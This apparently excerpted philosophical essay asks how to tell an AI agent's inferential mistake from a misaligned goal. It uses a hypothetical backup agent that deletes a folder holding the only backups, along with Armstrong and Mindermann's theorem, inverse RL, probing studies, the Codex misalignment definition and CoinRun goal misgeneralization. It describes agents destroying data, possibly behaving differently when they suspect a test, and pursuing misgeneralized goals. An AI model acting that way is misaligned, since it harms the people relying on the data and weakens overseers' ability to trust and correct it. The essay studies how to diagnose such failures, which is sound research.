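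The general principle does not predict which inferences a particular agent will miss, so Cherniak adds two empirical theories. One ranks inferences by how hard they are for that agent, and the other describes which of its beliefs are likely to be active at the same time. He presents these theories as the answer to Dennett's challenge, arguing that the minimum standard an agent must meet depends on its own psychology.

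### What a theory of error adds

A theory of error explains why an agent with the ascribed goal and beliefs would make this mistake in this situation. (It is unrelated to error theory in ethics.) Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, offers one for a man called Smith, who holds a lighted match near a gasoline tank to see whether it is empty. Smith isn't suicidal. He knows that flames ignite gasoline, since he lights bonfires with matches, and he knows that the match is burning, since he wouldn't touch the tip.

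Cherniak starts from the fact that people can think about only a few things at once and have to find the rest in memory by subject. Smith had filed the flammability of gasoline under ways of starting fires. He needed light, so he searched his memory for sources of light and found the match. The two beliefs were never active together, so he didn't draw the conclusion. Cherniak sees the same pattern in microbiologists who, at least a decade before Fleming discovered penicillin, knew that molds left bare spots in bacterial cultures and that bare spots indicated no growth. They had apparently filed the spots as laboratory lore about contamination, and didn't consider that molds might release something that stops bacteria.

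This explanation tells us more than calling Smith careless would. It identifies his search for light as the feature of the situation that made the inference fail. It predicts other failures where a task brings one fact to mind but not another, and fewer where the task brings up both. It also predicts that if someone asks Smith what a burning match does near gasoline, he should move the match, because the question brings both beliefs to mind. Cherniak cites the psychologist W. J. McGuire, who proposed that merely asking people to state logically related beliefs makes those beliefs more consistent, and called this the Socratic effect. If Smith had both facts in mind, said so, and still didn't see the danger, Cherniak would question whether he had really understood them or was being sincere.

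One rival explanation is that Smith briefly lost one of his beliefs. Cherniak objects that people constantly fail to act on a belief and then act on it again soon afterwards, so this explanation, applied generally, would have them changing their minds all day. Supposing that Smith briefly wanted to die would be no better if the wish affected nothing else he did. That explanation would be the desire-based counterpart of explaining his action as an error by saying that he just happened not to think.

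A good theory of error for the backup agent might be that it plans deletions from a list of folder sizes, which doesn't show links, and looks at links only when someone asks about them. Anyone with access to the list can check this. The theory predicts more losses on servers with many links, and no losses where the list shows links.

The probability of a mistake depends heavily on the company's theory of how the agent makes mistakes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose, leaving false beliefs aside, that before the deletion the company is 95 percent sure that the agent shares its priorities and gives 5 percent to the possibility that it ranks space first. Charity contributes only these starting probabilities. A space-first agent would certainly delete folder 7. If the company can't see why an agent with the right priorities would do so, it might put the chance of such a slip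 at 1 in 100. The mistake then has a weight of 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and the different goal a weight of 0.05, so the probability of a mistake is about 16 percent. Now suppose the company is equally charitable but knows that agents working from such a list overlook links in 40 percent of cases. The weight of the mistake rises to 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, and its probability to about 88 percent.

The different goal must also explain other things the agent did. Suppose the agent had earlier left folder A alone, although deleting it would have freed space. If a space-first agent would do that only one time in ten, and an agent with the right priorities always would, the weight of the different goal falls from 0.05 to 0.005. Even if we set the chance of a slip at 1 in 100 again, the probability of a mistake is now about 66 percent. A defender of the different goal could reply that the agent cares about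 backups except when it reaches them through a link. That would save the hypothesis, but the exception would need some evidence beyond the deletion that prompted it.

### Savage's error or Allais's preference?

Economists have a famous human example of this choice. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais presented some gambles to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms of rational choice imply that people should maximize expected utility. Savage described the gambles in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) as a lottery with a hundred tickets.

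| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

The first choice is between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second is between Gambles 3 and 4. Like many people, Savage initially preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. No way of valuing the money makes both choices maximize expected utility. Let winning nothing be worth 0, let $500,000 be worth 1, and let $2,500,000 be worth *v*. Preferring Gamble 1 requires

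1 > 0.89 + 0.1*v*, so *v* < 1.1.

Preferring Gamble 4 requires

0.1*v* > 0.11, so *v* > 1.1.

Savage concluded that he had made an error. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so he thought they should make no difference. If one of the other eleven tickets is drawn, both choices are between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He decided he would rather have the sure sum, and changed his second choice to Gamble 3. He compared himself to a car buyer who adds a radio because its cost looks trivial next to the price of the car, then realizes he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

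Allais defended the original pattern. He argued that a reasonable person can care about how the possible results are spread out, and especially about security when a certain win is available. Gamble 1 guarantees a win, while Gamble 2 carries a 1 percent risk of winning nothing. Gambles 3 and 4 both leave the person likely to win nothing, so neither offers security. On this view, the choices express a sensible preference, and Savage's axiom is at fault.

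The two men disagreed about what it is reasonable to want, but their dispute also illustrates the interpreter's choice between a mistake and a different goal. Savage kept his desires for money fixed and found a fault in how he had acted on them, while Allais kept the choices fixed and described a richer desire that made sense of them. Savage had a decent theory of the error. The part common to both options is hard to see when someone states the gambles as bare probabilities, and the car radio is an independent example of people comparing options badly because of how they are presented. The theory also predicts that people will change their choices once they see the tickets laid out, as Savage did.

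If Allais is right, someone who values certainty should pay more to reduce a risk from 1 percent to zero than from 50 percent to 49, and should keep the original preferences after studying the table. Many people do keep them. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments for and against Savage's axiom and found that people still violated it even after reading a clear statement of it. If these people were making an error, we would need a further theory to explain why it survived a clear explanation, so a preference like the one Allais described looks more plausible for them than it does for Savage.

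Even Savage's change of mind doesn't prove that his first choices were a mistake. He admitted that they still appealed to him, and the axiom they violated was his own. He may have seen from the table what he had preferred all along, or his wish to be consistent may have outweighed a real liking for certainty. The same doubt arises if the backup agent stops deleting linked folders after someone explains the problem to it. It may now see a consequence it had missed, or it may have learned what the company will tolerate.

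### Interpreting something that isn't human

The principle of humanity and Lewis's principle of charity both have interpreters use themselves as a guide to the one they are interpreting. This is a reasonable start with another person, who has similar memories, needs and weaknesses. A language model acquired its abilities by predicting text and from further training, and it may fail where no competent person would, or easily do something people find hard. So the fact that no person would have missed something is poor evidence that the model didn't miss it. Interpreters who sympathize with a model as they would with a person can also choose the wrong excuse for it. The administrator forgot a file over the course of a day, but an agent that had both files in its input when it chose needs a different explanation.

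Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a similar risk in research that looks for beliefs and desires inside language models. In work on a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, the results depended heavily on whether researchers classified the features of the game by color or by whose turn it was. Color was the more obvious category to a human observer, but not necessarily the one the model used. They also point out that a model may accept a claim as a basis for action without believing it, and that distinguishing acceptance from belief requires observing the model's behavior as the evidence and the practical stakes vary.

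Dennett had a partial answer to this objection in 1971. He thought we could ascribe beliefs and desires to creatures on another planet that are nothing like us, without assuming that they share any human hopes or weaknesses. We would bring only the general categories of rationality, perception and action, and rely on natural selection to have given the creatures responses that suit their needs. For a trained system, training can play the part of natural selection. But training favors whatever behavior scores well, and that may not be what the company later asks for. The desires a system "ought to have" by this reasoning could therefore be the company's or those that the scoring encouraged.

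Lewis later stopped interpreting Karl in isolation. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he considers a defective Texas Instruments calculator. A state of its hardware counts as storing a certain number in a certain register because it does so in calculators of the same model, even if it no longer does in this one. Similarly, he says the right interpretation of a person's attitudes is the one that works best for the person's kind, including how members of that kind would behave in other circumstances. For the backup agent, other runs of the same model seem a more suitable kind than human administrators. If ascribing a high value to the backups works well across those runs, the company can ascribe it here too, despite one bad deletion. But Lewis insists that exceptions must be rare. If the agent regularly destroys backups when links are involved, the company needs a theory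 of error for links.

Knowing how a model was trained can supply such a theory without the assumption that the model resembles a human. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted where language models would fail from the fact that they had been trained to predict the next word in internet text. They expected models to do worse when the correct answer was an improbable piece of text, even if its probability had no bearing on the problem. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the hidden message was probable and 13 percent of the time when it was improbable. A person who knows the cipher can work letter by letter and would have much less trouble with an improbable message, so the principle of humanity would have been a poor guide to this error. The theory based on training explains why the failures occur where they do and predicts more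 of them. A dislike of improbable messages would also explain the scores, but there is no other evidence for it.

Training can also explain an unwanted goal, as Lewis's remark about raw eel suggests, so the better explanation depends on how the agent was trained. Suppose the backup agent practiced on thousands of servers where no folder had links to any other, and lost points whenever it destroyed a backup. Its training rewarded protecting backups but gave it no occasion to learn to check links. The company should then expect it to overlook links whether or not anything valuable is at stake. Suppose instead that the practice servers were full of links and the score counted only freed space. Tracing links would have helped the agent find more space to free, and it would have had no reason to spare the backups it found. The company should then expect it to delete backups even when they are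 in plain view.

A training record of either sort would count for more than the company's general goodwill toward the agent. It would still be direct evidence only of what the training encouraged, not of what the agent learned, because different habits of reasoning and different desires can earn the same score. If the practice servers had no links and the score also ignored backups, the same record would support both explanations of the deletion.

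## Can behavior alone decide between them?

A company with no useful training record cannot settle the matter just by watching the agent for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even someone who could predict everything an agent would ever do could not work out what it wants without assuming something about its goals or its reasoning. They were writing about machines that learn what people want by observing them, but the mathematics is the same when people observe a machine.

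### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, represents what the agent wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, *P*, contains everything about how the agent reasons, including its biases and the steps it skips. It turns the reward function into a policy, π, which is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it could meet. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if *P*(*R*) = π.

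This case reuses folders A and 7 from the backup example and adds folder 3, which holds temporary files that nobody needs. The agent chooses whether to delete each folder, making each choice on a fresh copy of the server. Leaving a folder alone is worth 0 to the company. The values of deleting one come from the earlier calculation, divided by 100 to fit the scale.

| Folder | What the agent does | Company's reward for deleting it |
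|---|---|---|
| 3 | Deletes it | 0.01 |
| A | Leaves it | −0.99 |
| 7 | Deletes it | −0.99 |

A faultless planner with the company's reward function would delete only folder 3. We can explain the agent's policy as a mistake by combining the company's reward function with a link-blind planner, which chooses correctly for folders 3 and A but treats folder 7 like folder 3. We can also explain it as a different goal by combining a faultless planner with a reward function that gives 0.01 for deleting folder 7, because it counts losing backups as bad only when the agent deletes the folder that holds them. Both pairs fit the agent's behavior.

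Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem implies that there are many more. Its main part is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner produces π from *R*. To prove this, let *P* be the planner that produces π from every reward function, so *P*(*R*) = π. The theorem also states that any planner able to produce a policy does so from some reward function, which is true by definition.

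The agent's behavior can therefore rule out some planners, such as one that never deletes anything, but it cannot rule out any reward function. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do with folder 12 or after any warning.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers reward functions from behavior, already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is that doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. This is harmless because the agent's preferences stay in the same order. The second is that several goals can make the same behavior optimal in one environment, but observing an optimal agent in enough other environments will distinguish them. The theorem's ambiguity arises when the agent might not be optimal, and observing it in other environments may not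 remove it.

Armstrong and Mindermann build three compatible pairs from the policy alone and call them degenerate. The first has an indifferent planner, which deletes folders 3 and 7 and leaves folder A whatever the reward function is, and a reward function that is 0 everywhere. The second has a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to the alternative, so the agent always gets what it wants. The third has an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest reward, and a reward function that gives −1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to the alternative, so the agent is always wrong.

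The double negative in the anti-greedy pair works for any other pair too. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the company's function, the new function rewards destroying backups and slightly penalizes free space. If we pair it with a planner that reverses the signs back and then does what the link-blind planner does, the policy stays the same.

All these pairs produce the same behavior now, but which one is right matters if the company improves the agent's reasoning and leaves its goal alone. We can represent that change by keeping each reward function and replacing its planner with a faultless one.

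| Explanation of the present policy | What the agent would do after the improvement |
|---|---|
| Link-blind planner, company's reward | Delete folder 3 only |
| Faultless planner, reward that ignores indirect losses | Delete folders 3 and 7, as now |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Anything, since all actions are worth the same |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever it does | Delete folders 3 and 7, as now |
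| Anti-greedy planner, that reward negated | Delete folder A only |
| Reversed link-blind planner, company's reward reversed | Delete folders A and 7 |

A machine that has to serve the goals it infers can do very badly if it chooses the wrong pair. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall. In a single choice between two actions worth 1 and −1, the largest shortfall is 2. A machine that doesn't know which action is which can limit its expected shortfall to 1 by tossing a coin, but it can't guarantee anything better.

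### Why a preference for simplicity is not enough

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and the usual way to rule out contrived explanations is Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing being measured.

Suppose the shortest program for the agent's policy is 10,000 bits long. We can get the policy from any compatible pair by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than 10,000 bits. But we can also turn the policy's program into a degenerate pair by adding an instruction such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this program does". If that takes 50 bits, the degenerate pair needs at most 10,050 bits, which is close to the length of the simplest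 possible pair.

The pair with the reversed rewards is about as complex as the original, because it only adds two minus signs. So even an observer who had somehow ruled out the degenerate pairs would still have two candidate goals of similar complexity, the company's goal and its exact opposite.

Two pairs of similar complexity can still differ widely in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so a difference of ten bits makes one pair about a thousand times as probable as the other. But which pair is simpler depends on the choice of programming language rather than on evidence about the agent. A language with a built-in instruction for finding the largest number, and none for the smallest, will favor the pair that maximizes, while a language with only the opposite instruction will favor its reverse.

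The dependence on language also limits the other results. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which the right pair has the one-character program "0" and every other pair requires an extremely long one. They restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the instructions that turn one pair into another are short, but how short they must be is a matter of judgment. They therefore describe their statements about human policies and reasonable languages as semi-formal.

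Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also requires the explanation we want to be more complex than the degenerate ones, which they conjecture but don't prove. One reason they give is that a sensible account of a person has to record the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and may change their minds when the questions are asked in a different order, so choosing one account seems to add information that the policy doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann add that many people have tried and failed to find a simple method for identifying the right pair.

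These arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the simplest way of generating the policy. The policy is complex too, and its shortest program might run a link-blind search over a stored set of values, which is plausible for software. The sensible pair would then be about as short as a pair can be, while the degenerate pairs would need that same program plus their extra instructions. Under a standard simplicity prior, 50 extra bits would count heavily against them. The reversed pair would still be within a few bits of the sensible one, so this part of the argument holds even if the conjecture is false.

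Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. If we count running time as well as length, the indifferent planner with zero reward still does well, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Asking only for a simple planner, or only for a simple reward function, doesn't work because every degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but would probably allow new ones that use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

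Occam's razor usually helps to choose between theories that predict different things. These pairs all predict the same behavior, so testing their predictions can't correct a bad choice. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes two purposes for ascribing beliefs and desires to a system. Dennett's interpreter does it to predict what the system will do, whereas someone who hopes to satisfy the system's preferences does it to find out what they are.

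### How assumptions turn behavior into evidence

People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not get from observing behavior. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Lewis's principles of charity and rationalization are natural candidates. Even the weak assumption that the agent usually does what serves its goal lets us reject the anti-greedy pair, under which the agent is wrong about all three folders, and the reversed link-blind pair, under which it is wrong about two of them.

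The theorem concerns only what can be inferred from behavior, so other evidence, such as a training record, may support an assumption of this kind. But the company needs some assumption before it can use the deletion as evidence.

Suppose the company considers only two hypotheses. The first, which it gives a probability of 0.8, is that the agent shares the company's priorities but sometimes overlooks links. The second, which it gives a probability of 0.2, is that the agent ranks space above backups. The company expects the first kind of agent to delete folder 7 with probability 0.3, and the second with probability 0.9. After the deletion, the mistake hypothesis has a weight of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the different-goal hypothesis has a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability of a mistake is now 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.18), or about 0.57.

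The company then repeats the trial on a fresh copy of the server, but this time it includes in the instructions the missing conclusion that deleting folder 7 will destroy the only backups. It now expects a careless agent to delete the folder with probability 0.05 and a space-first agent to do so with probability 0.85.

| | Agent deletes folder 7 again | Agent leaves folder 7 alone |
|---|---|---|
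| Weight of the mistake | 0.24 × 0.05 = 0.012 | 0.24 × 0.95 = 0.228 |
| Weight of the different goal | 0.18 × 0.85 = 0.153 | 0.18 × 0.15 = 0.027 |
| Favored explanation | Different goal, 0.93 | Mistake, 0.89 |

Either result moves the company a long way from 0.57, but this doesn't refute the theorem, because the size of the shift depends mostly on the likelihoods, which contain assumptions about how the agent reasons. The figure of 0.05 is based on the assumption that an agent that wants to keep the backups will nearly always act on a plain warning. If the company thought such an agent would miss the warning and delete the folder with probability 0.6, a second deletion would raise the probability of a different goal to only 0.52. The figure of 0.85 is based on the assumption that a space-first agent won't suspect a test and hold back. If the company thought suspicion would lower that agent's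 probability of deletion to 0.15, restraint would raise the probability of a mistake only from 0.57 to 0.60.

The company's comparison also omits the degenerate pairs. An indifferent planner built to match the record gives that record a probability of 1, higher than either hypothesis can give it. Only a very low starting probability justifies excluding this planner, and the behavior itself provides no basis for setting it that low.

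Once the company has a set of hypotheses, it can calculate in advance which trial it is likely to learn most from. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) uses expected information gain, which is the uncertainty before a trial minus the average uncertainty after it. One bit of information would settle an evenly balanced question. Starting from 0.57, the company would gain about 0.29 bits on average by repeating the original trial unchanged, and about 0.54 bits by stating the conclusion first.

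Dubey and colleagues apply the measure to planners that can look ahead only a limited number of steps and remember only a limited number of facts. The planners choose paths through branching trees and pay to reveal the rewards along the way. Behavior shows these limits clearly in some environments but is ambiguous in others, and no single environment was best for every purpose. But the method chooses trials that distinguish between planners already under consideration, and may not reveal that the right one is missing.

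### Inferring the goal and the reasoning together

Several research groups have written programs that infer an agent's goals and the limits of its reasoning together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes one that allows for false beliefs and temptation. In one example, a person walks toward a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store and ends up eating there. Another branch of the donut store was closer to the starting point, so the route was poor whichever food the person preferred.

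One model of temptation divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. $110 tomorrow is then worth 110 ÷ 2 = $55, less than $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth 110 ÷ 32 = $3.44, more than $100 in 30 days, which is worth 100 ÷ 31 = $3.23. Someone who discounts rewards this way can prefer a cafe from a distance but prefer donuts when standing next to a donut store.

The program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, temptation and random noise, and calculates how probable each one makes the observed route. In one test, a person chose donuts twice and the cafe once, taking a detour on the cafe trip that would have avoided temptation. The program calculated a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the cafe, whereas a version without temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 percent judged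 that the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is weak evidence that people in general make the same inference.

Their other experiments show more clearly how background information affects the choice of explanation. People who had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice, and knew that the walker had accurate information, rated temptation as the best explanation of the donut trip. Without that background, people more often suggested that the walker didn't know about the closer store or liked the second one better. Evans and colleagues conclude that a few actions are often not enough to identify a single set of preferences, so their program reports a range of explanations.

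Many earlier programs treated mistakes as random noise, so that an agent usually takes the better action and occasionally slips. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can produce a false inference about goals. In a maze puzzle, an agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It uses a key on the first door instead of collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second. People recognized the red gem as its goal as soon as the first door opened. The noise-based program assumed the agent had planned its whole route, so at that moment it shifted probability to a yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

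Alanqary and colleagues replaced this assumption with a planner that looks only a few steps ahead before acting, building on *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). The new program's judgments correlated with people's at 0.87 across 16 sequences of moves, although it did slightly worse than the noise-based program when the only mistakes were slips in single actions. It succeeded partly because the list of possible goals contained only three gems, which ruled out the possibility that the agent wanted to end up in front of a locked door.

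These programs depend on someone knowing in advance which kinds of mistakes to expect. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. In their example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A program that allows only for random noise can't determine whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

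Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Shah and colleagues had to make some assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar tasks, then tried two further assumptions separately. One version of their method learned the planner from tasks where the goal was known. The other started with a nearly optimal planner and adjusted the planner and the goals together.

They tested both on simulated agents moving around grids, some of them shortsighted or overconfident, and measured how much of the available reward pursuing the inferred goal would earn. The averages were about 90 percent with known goals and 86 percent with the nearly optimal start, compared with 80 percent for a method that assumed random noise and 67 percent for one that assumed perfect rationality. Learning the planner introduced error because the neural network could only approximate it. For a perfectly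 rational agent, an exact planner recovered 98 percent of the reward, while the learned planners recovered about 87 percent.

When Shah and colleagues removed the nearly optimal start, the average fell from 86 percent to less than 3. Yet this version better predicted what the agents would do after the walls moved. For the perfectly rational agent, it predicted 72 percent of the actions correctly, compared with 64 percent for the version that had recovered the goals. A program can therefore predict behavior better while getting the goal almost completely wrong, as the theorem suggests.

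The company could first learn how the agent plans by going back to the test on folders of no value, where the goal is known because both kinds of agent want to free as much space as possible. It could then use that knowledge to infer the agent's goal when backups are at stake. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that learning the planner and the goal in separate steps differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's case, where the observer has to learn both from a single stream of data. The company would still be assuming that the agent plans the same way in both situations.

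More recent work extends the list of limits that a program can infer. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimated which objects an agent tends to overlook and tested their method on simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic. An agent that overlooks links between folders has a similar limit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) more cautiously leaves open which picture of the world an agent has, and examines which actions it might take under any of the pictures that fit its past behavior. A company that couldn't tell whether an agent had made a mistake or had a different goal could still use that range of possible actions to decide whether to let it delete anything.

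### What the inside of a system could add

Two agents can have the same policy and run different programs, so looking inside them may reveal a difference that their behavior doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and must decide whether to call or fold against Bob. Bob can beat her only with two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and two goals that are exact opposites in this hand could explain why. She may want Bob's money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose.

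Alice's program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when the chance is above one half, or it might estimate the chance from Bob's behavior and call when the chance is below one half. Reading the program would settle what she wanted, provided that the parts labeled "cards" and "chance of winning" stand for those things. A brain or a neural network has no such labels, so establishing what its internal states represent takes further assumptions and evidence.

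Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to do this with a small language model, gpt-oss-20b, that had to fetch a key and open a door on a grid. They trained classifiers, known as probes, to read the model's position and the state of the key and door from its internal activity, and used its choices to infer how much it valued each state. They then calculated a "belief-action gap", the value of the best action given the decoded beliefs minus the value of the action the model took.

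To apply the gap to folder 7, the company would first have to know how much the agent valued the backups. Suppose probes showed that the agent expected to lose them. The gap would be 99 if the agent valued them at 100, which would make the deletion a serious mistake, and 0 if it valued them at 0.5. If the company inferred the value from the deletion itself, by assuming that the agent does what it thinks best, it would get a value below 1 and the gap would be 0.

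Okcu and colleagues estimated values from 200 attempts at the task. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because they still had to assume that the model tends to choose actions leading to states it values. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. The average gap fell from 0.47 when the model had to act immediately to 0.27 when it could reason first. But the estimated values predicted only 29 percent of its immediate actions and 45 percent of its actions after reasoning, where guessing among the four moves would be right 25 percent of the time. With estimates this uncertain, a large gap may only mean that the estimate of what the model wanted was wrong.

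In three failures that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. Unlike deleting folder 7, walking into a wall serves no goal that a user would be likely to suspect, so a failure of inference is the more natural explanation. But the separate question may have brought up a fact that the model was not using when it moved, and Okcu and colleagues say their measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of a failure.

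## How do AI researchers separate lack of ability from a misaligned goal?

AI researchers rarely speak of inferential failures. They more often divide bad outcomes into capability failures, which happen because a system could not do what its users wanted, and failures due to a misaligned goal, one that conflicts with what the developer or user intended. The backup agent doesn't fit neatly into either class. If it read both files and missed what they implied, it may still have been capable of working that out, and its goal may have been the one the company intended.

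Researchers have tried to distinguish lack of ability from a misaligned goal by asking what the system could have done, what it knew, and whether it makes the same error every time. These criteria lead to different conclusions about some versions of the backup agent.

### What the system could have done

OpenAI defined misalignment by ability in an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), its paper on Codex, a language model that writes computer programs. The researchers were looking for problems that would persist or get worse as models became more capable. According to an informal definition already in use, a model is aligned with a user if and only if it intends to do what the user wants. Because it is unclear whether a model like Codex has intentions, they replaced intention with two abilities. A model is misaligned if it produces output B where the user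 would prefer output A, and it is both

- capable of producing A, and
- capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

They offered this only as a sufficient condition, so a model that doesn't meet it may still be misaligned in some other way.

"Capable" has a broad meaning here. A model is capable of a task if a better prompt, or training on far less data than it originally learned from, would get it to perform the task. The prompt or training must bring out an ability the model already has instead of adding one. A model is also capable of a task if it can do something else that requires it.

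To test Codex, the researchers wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as a count that is off by one, for 30 of 158 programming problems. They then gave Codex all 158 problems with three examples of correct code, three buggy examples or no examples. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, although its work after the correct ones showed that it could do better. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. The gap between its results after correct and buggy examples grew with the size of the model.

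The researchers measured how well Codex could write code, but they assumed that it could tell what the user wanted, reasoning that a little further training would easily teach it to detect the instruction. The evidence for this second ability is therefore weaker. The researchers also considered whether the buggy examples were so unfamiliar that Codex couldn't write good code after them, but they thought this unlikely to matter much because the public code in its training data contains plenty of similar bugs.

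The Codex paper argues that the model is better described as "trying" to continue a text in the way it began than as "trying" to help. That would explain why Codex writes buggy code after buggy examples. Larger models should be better at imitating what came before, so it would also explain why the gap between code written after clean examples and code written after buggy ones grows with model size. But larger models also write better code after clean examples, so the gap could grow simply because their code has more room to get worse.

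In the backup example, A is leaving folder 7 alone and B is deleting it. Any agent can leave a folder alone, so it easily meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because telling which folders the company wants deleted and which it wants kept requires tracing what else a deletion removes. Suppose the agent spares folder 7 once the instructions remind it to check for links. The reminder doesn't contain the answer, so the agent seems to have had the ability already. It then meets both conditions and counts as misaligned. But it may value the backups at 100 and simply not have connected the two files, in which case the definition counts a failure of inference as misalignment, just as it would a different goal.

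This makes some sense for OpenAI's purpose, because if an agent can trace links but doesn't, a more capable successor may not either. For our question, though, the definition is both too broad and too narrow. It is too narrow because an agent that can't trace links doesn't meet the second condition when it deletes folder 7, even if it cares nothing for backups and would have deleted them knowingly. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to a similar problem in security testing, where some agents appear safe only because they lack the skill to carry out an attacker's instructions.

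### A skilled agent and a coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguished the two by whether a trained system keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions. If it stops doing anything sensible, they call this a failure of capability generalization. If it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded, they call this goal misgeneralization. Other researchers had drawn this distinction by 2019, and informal discussions of goal misgeneralization go back at least to 2016, but Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it experimentally.

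One experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

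More varied training largely prevented this. Agents were much better at pursuing the coin when just 2 percent of their training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later pursued coins wherever they were placed.

Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal test for whether an agent has kept its skills. It compares how well two hypotheses predict the agent's behavior: that the agent is pursuing some goal, and that it is a "device" following a fixed rule without a goal. If the agent earns little reward and the goal hypothesis predicts its behavior better, it has misgeneralized its goal. In a small maze, an agent that reliably went to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorized a route, and got stuck when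 it started somewhere else, had a probability of about 0.07.

The backup agent would probably look goal-directed on this test under either explanation, because deleting folder 7 is a competent way to free space. An agent that ranks space above backups would look skilled, and so would one that wants to keep the backups but fails to make one inference, since its other skills are intact. The test can identify an agent that is struggling in general, but inferential failures often happen during otherwise competent work.

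#### Did the agent want something else, or miss the coin?

Even the CoinRun behavior could have an explanation other than a different goal. Langosco and colleagues themselves write that an agent trained this way "might not recognize the coin" in a new position. Such an agent could still have the coin as its goal but be wrong about what or where it is.

In one version of the game, the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. If it had been looking for a coin next to the wall, it should have stopped there. Instead, it continued right all 114 times it reached the wall. This is some evidence that the agent wasn't trying to reach the coin's old location either, and a goal of moving right fits its behavior better.

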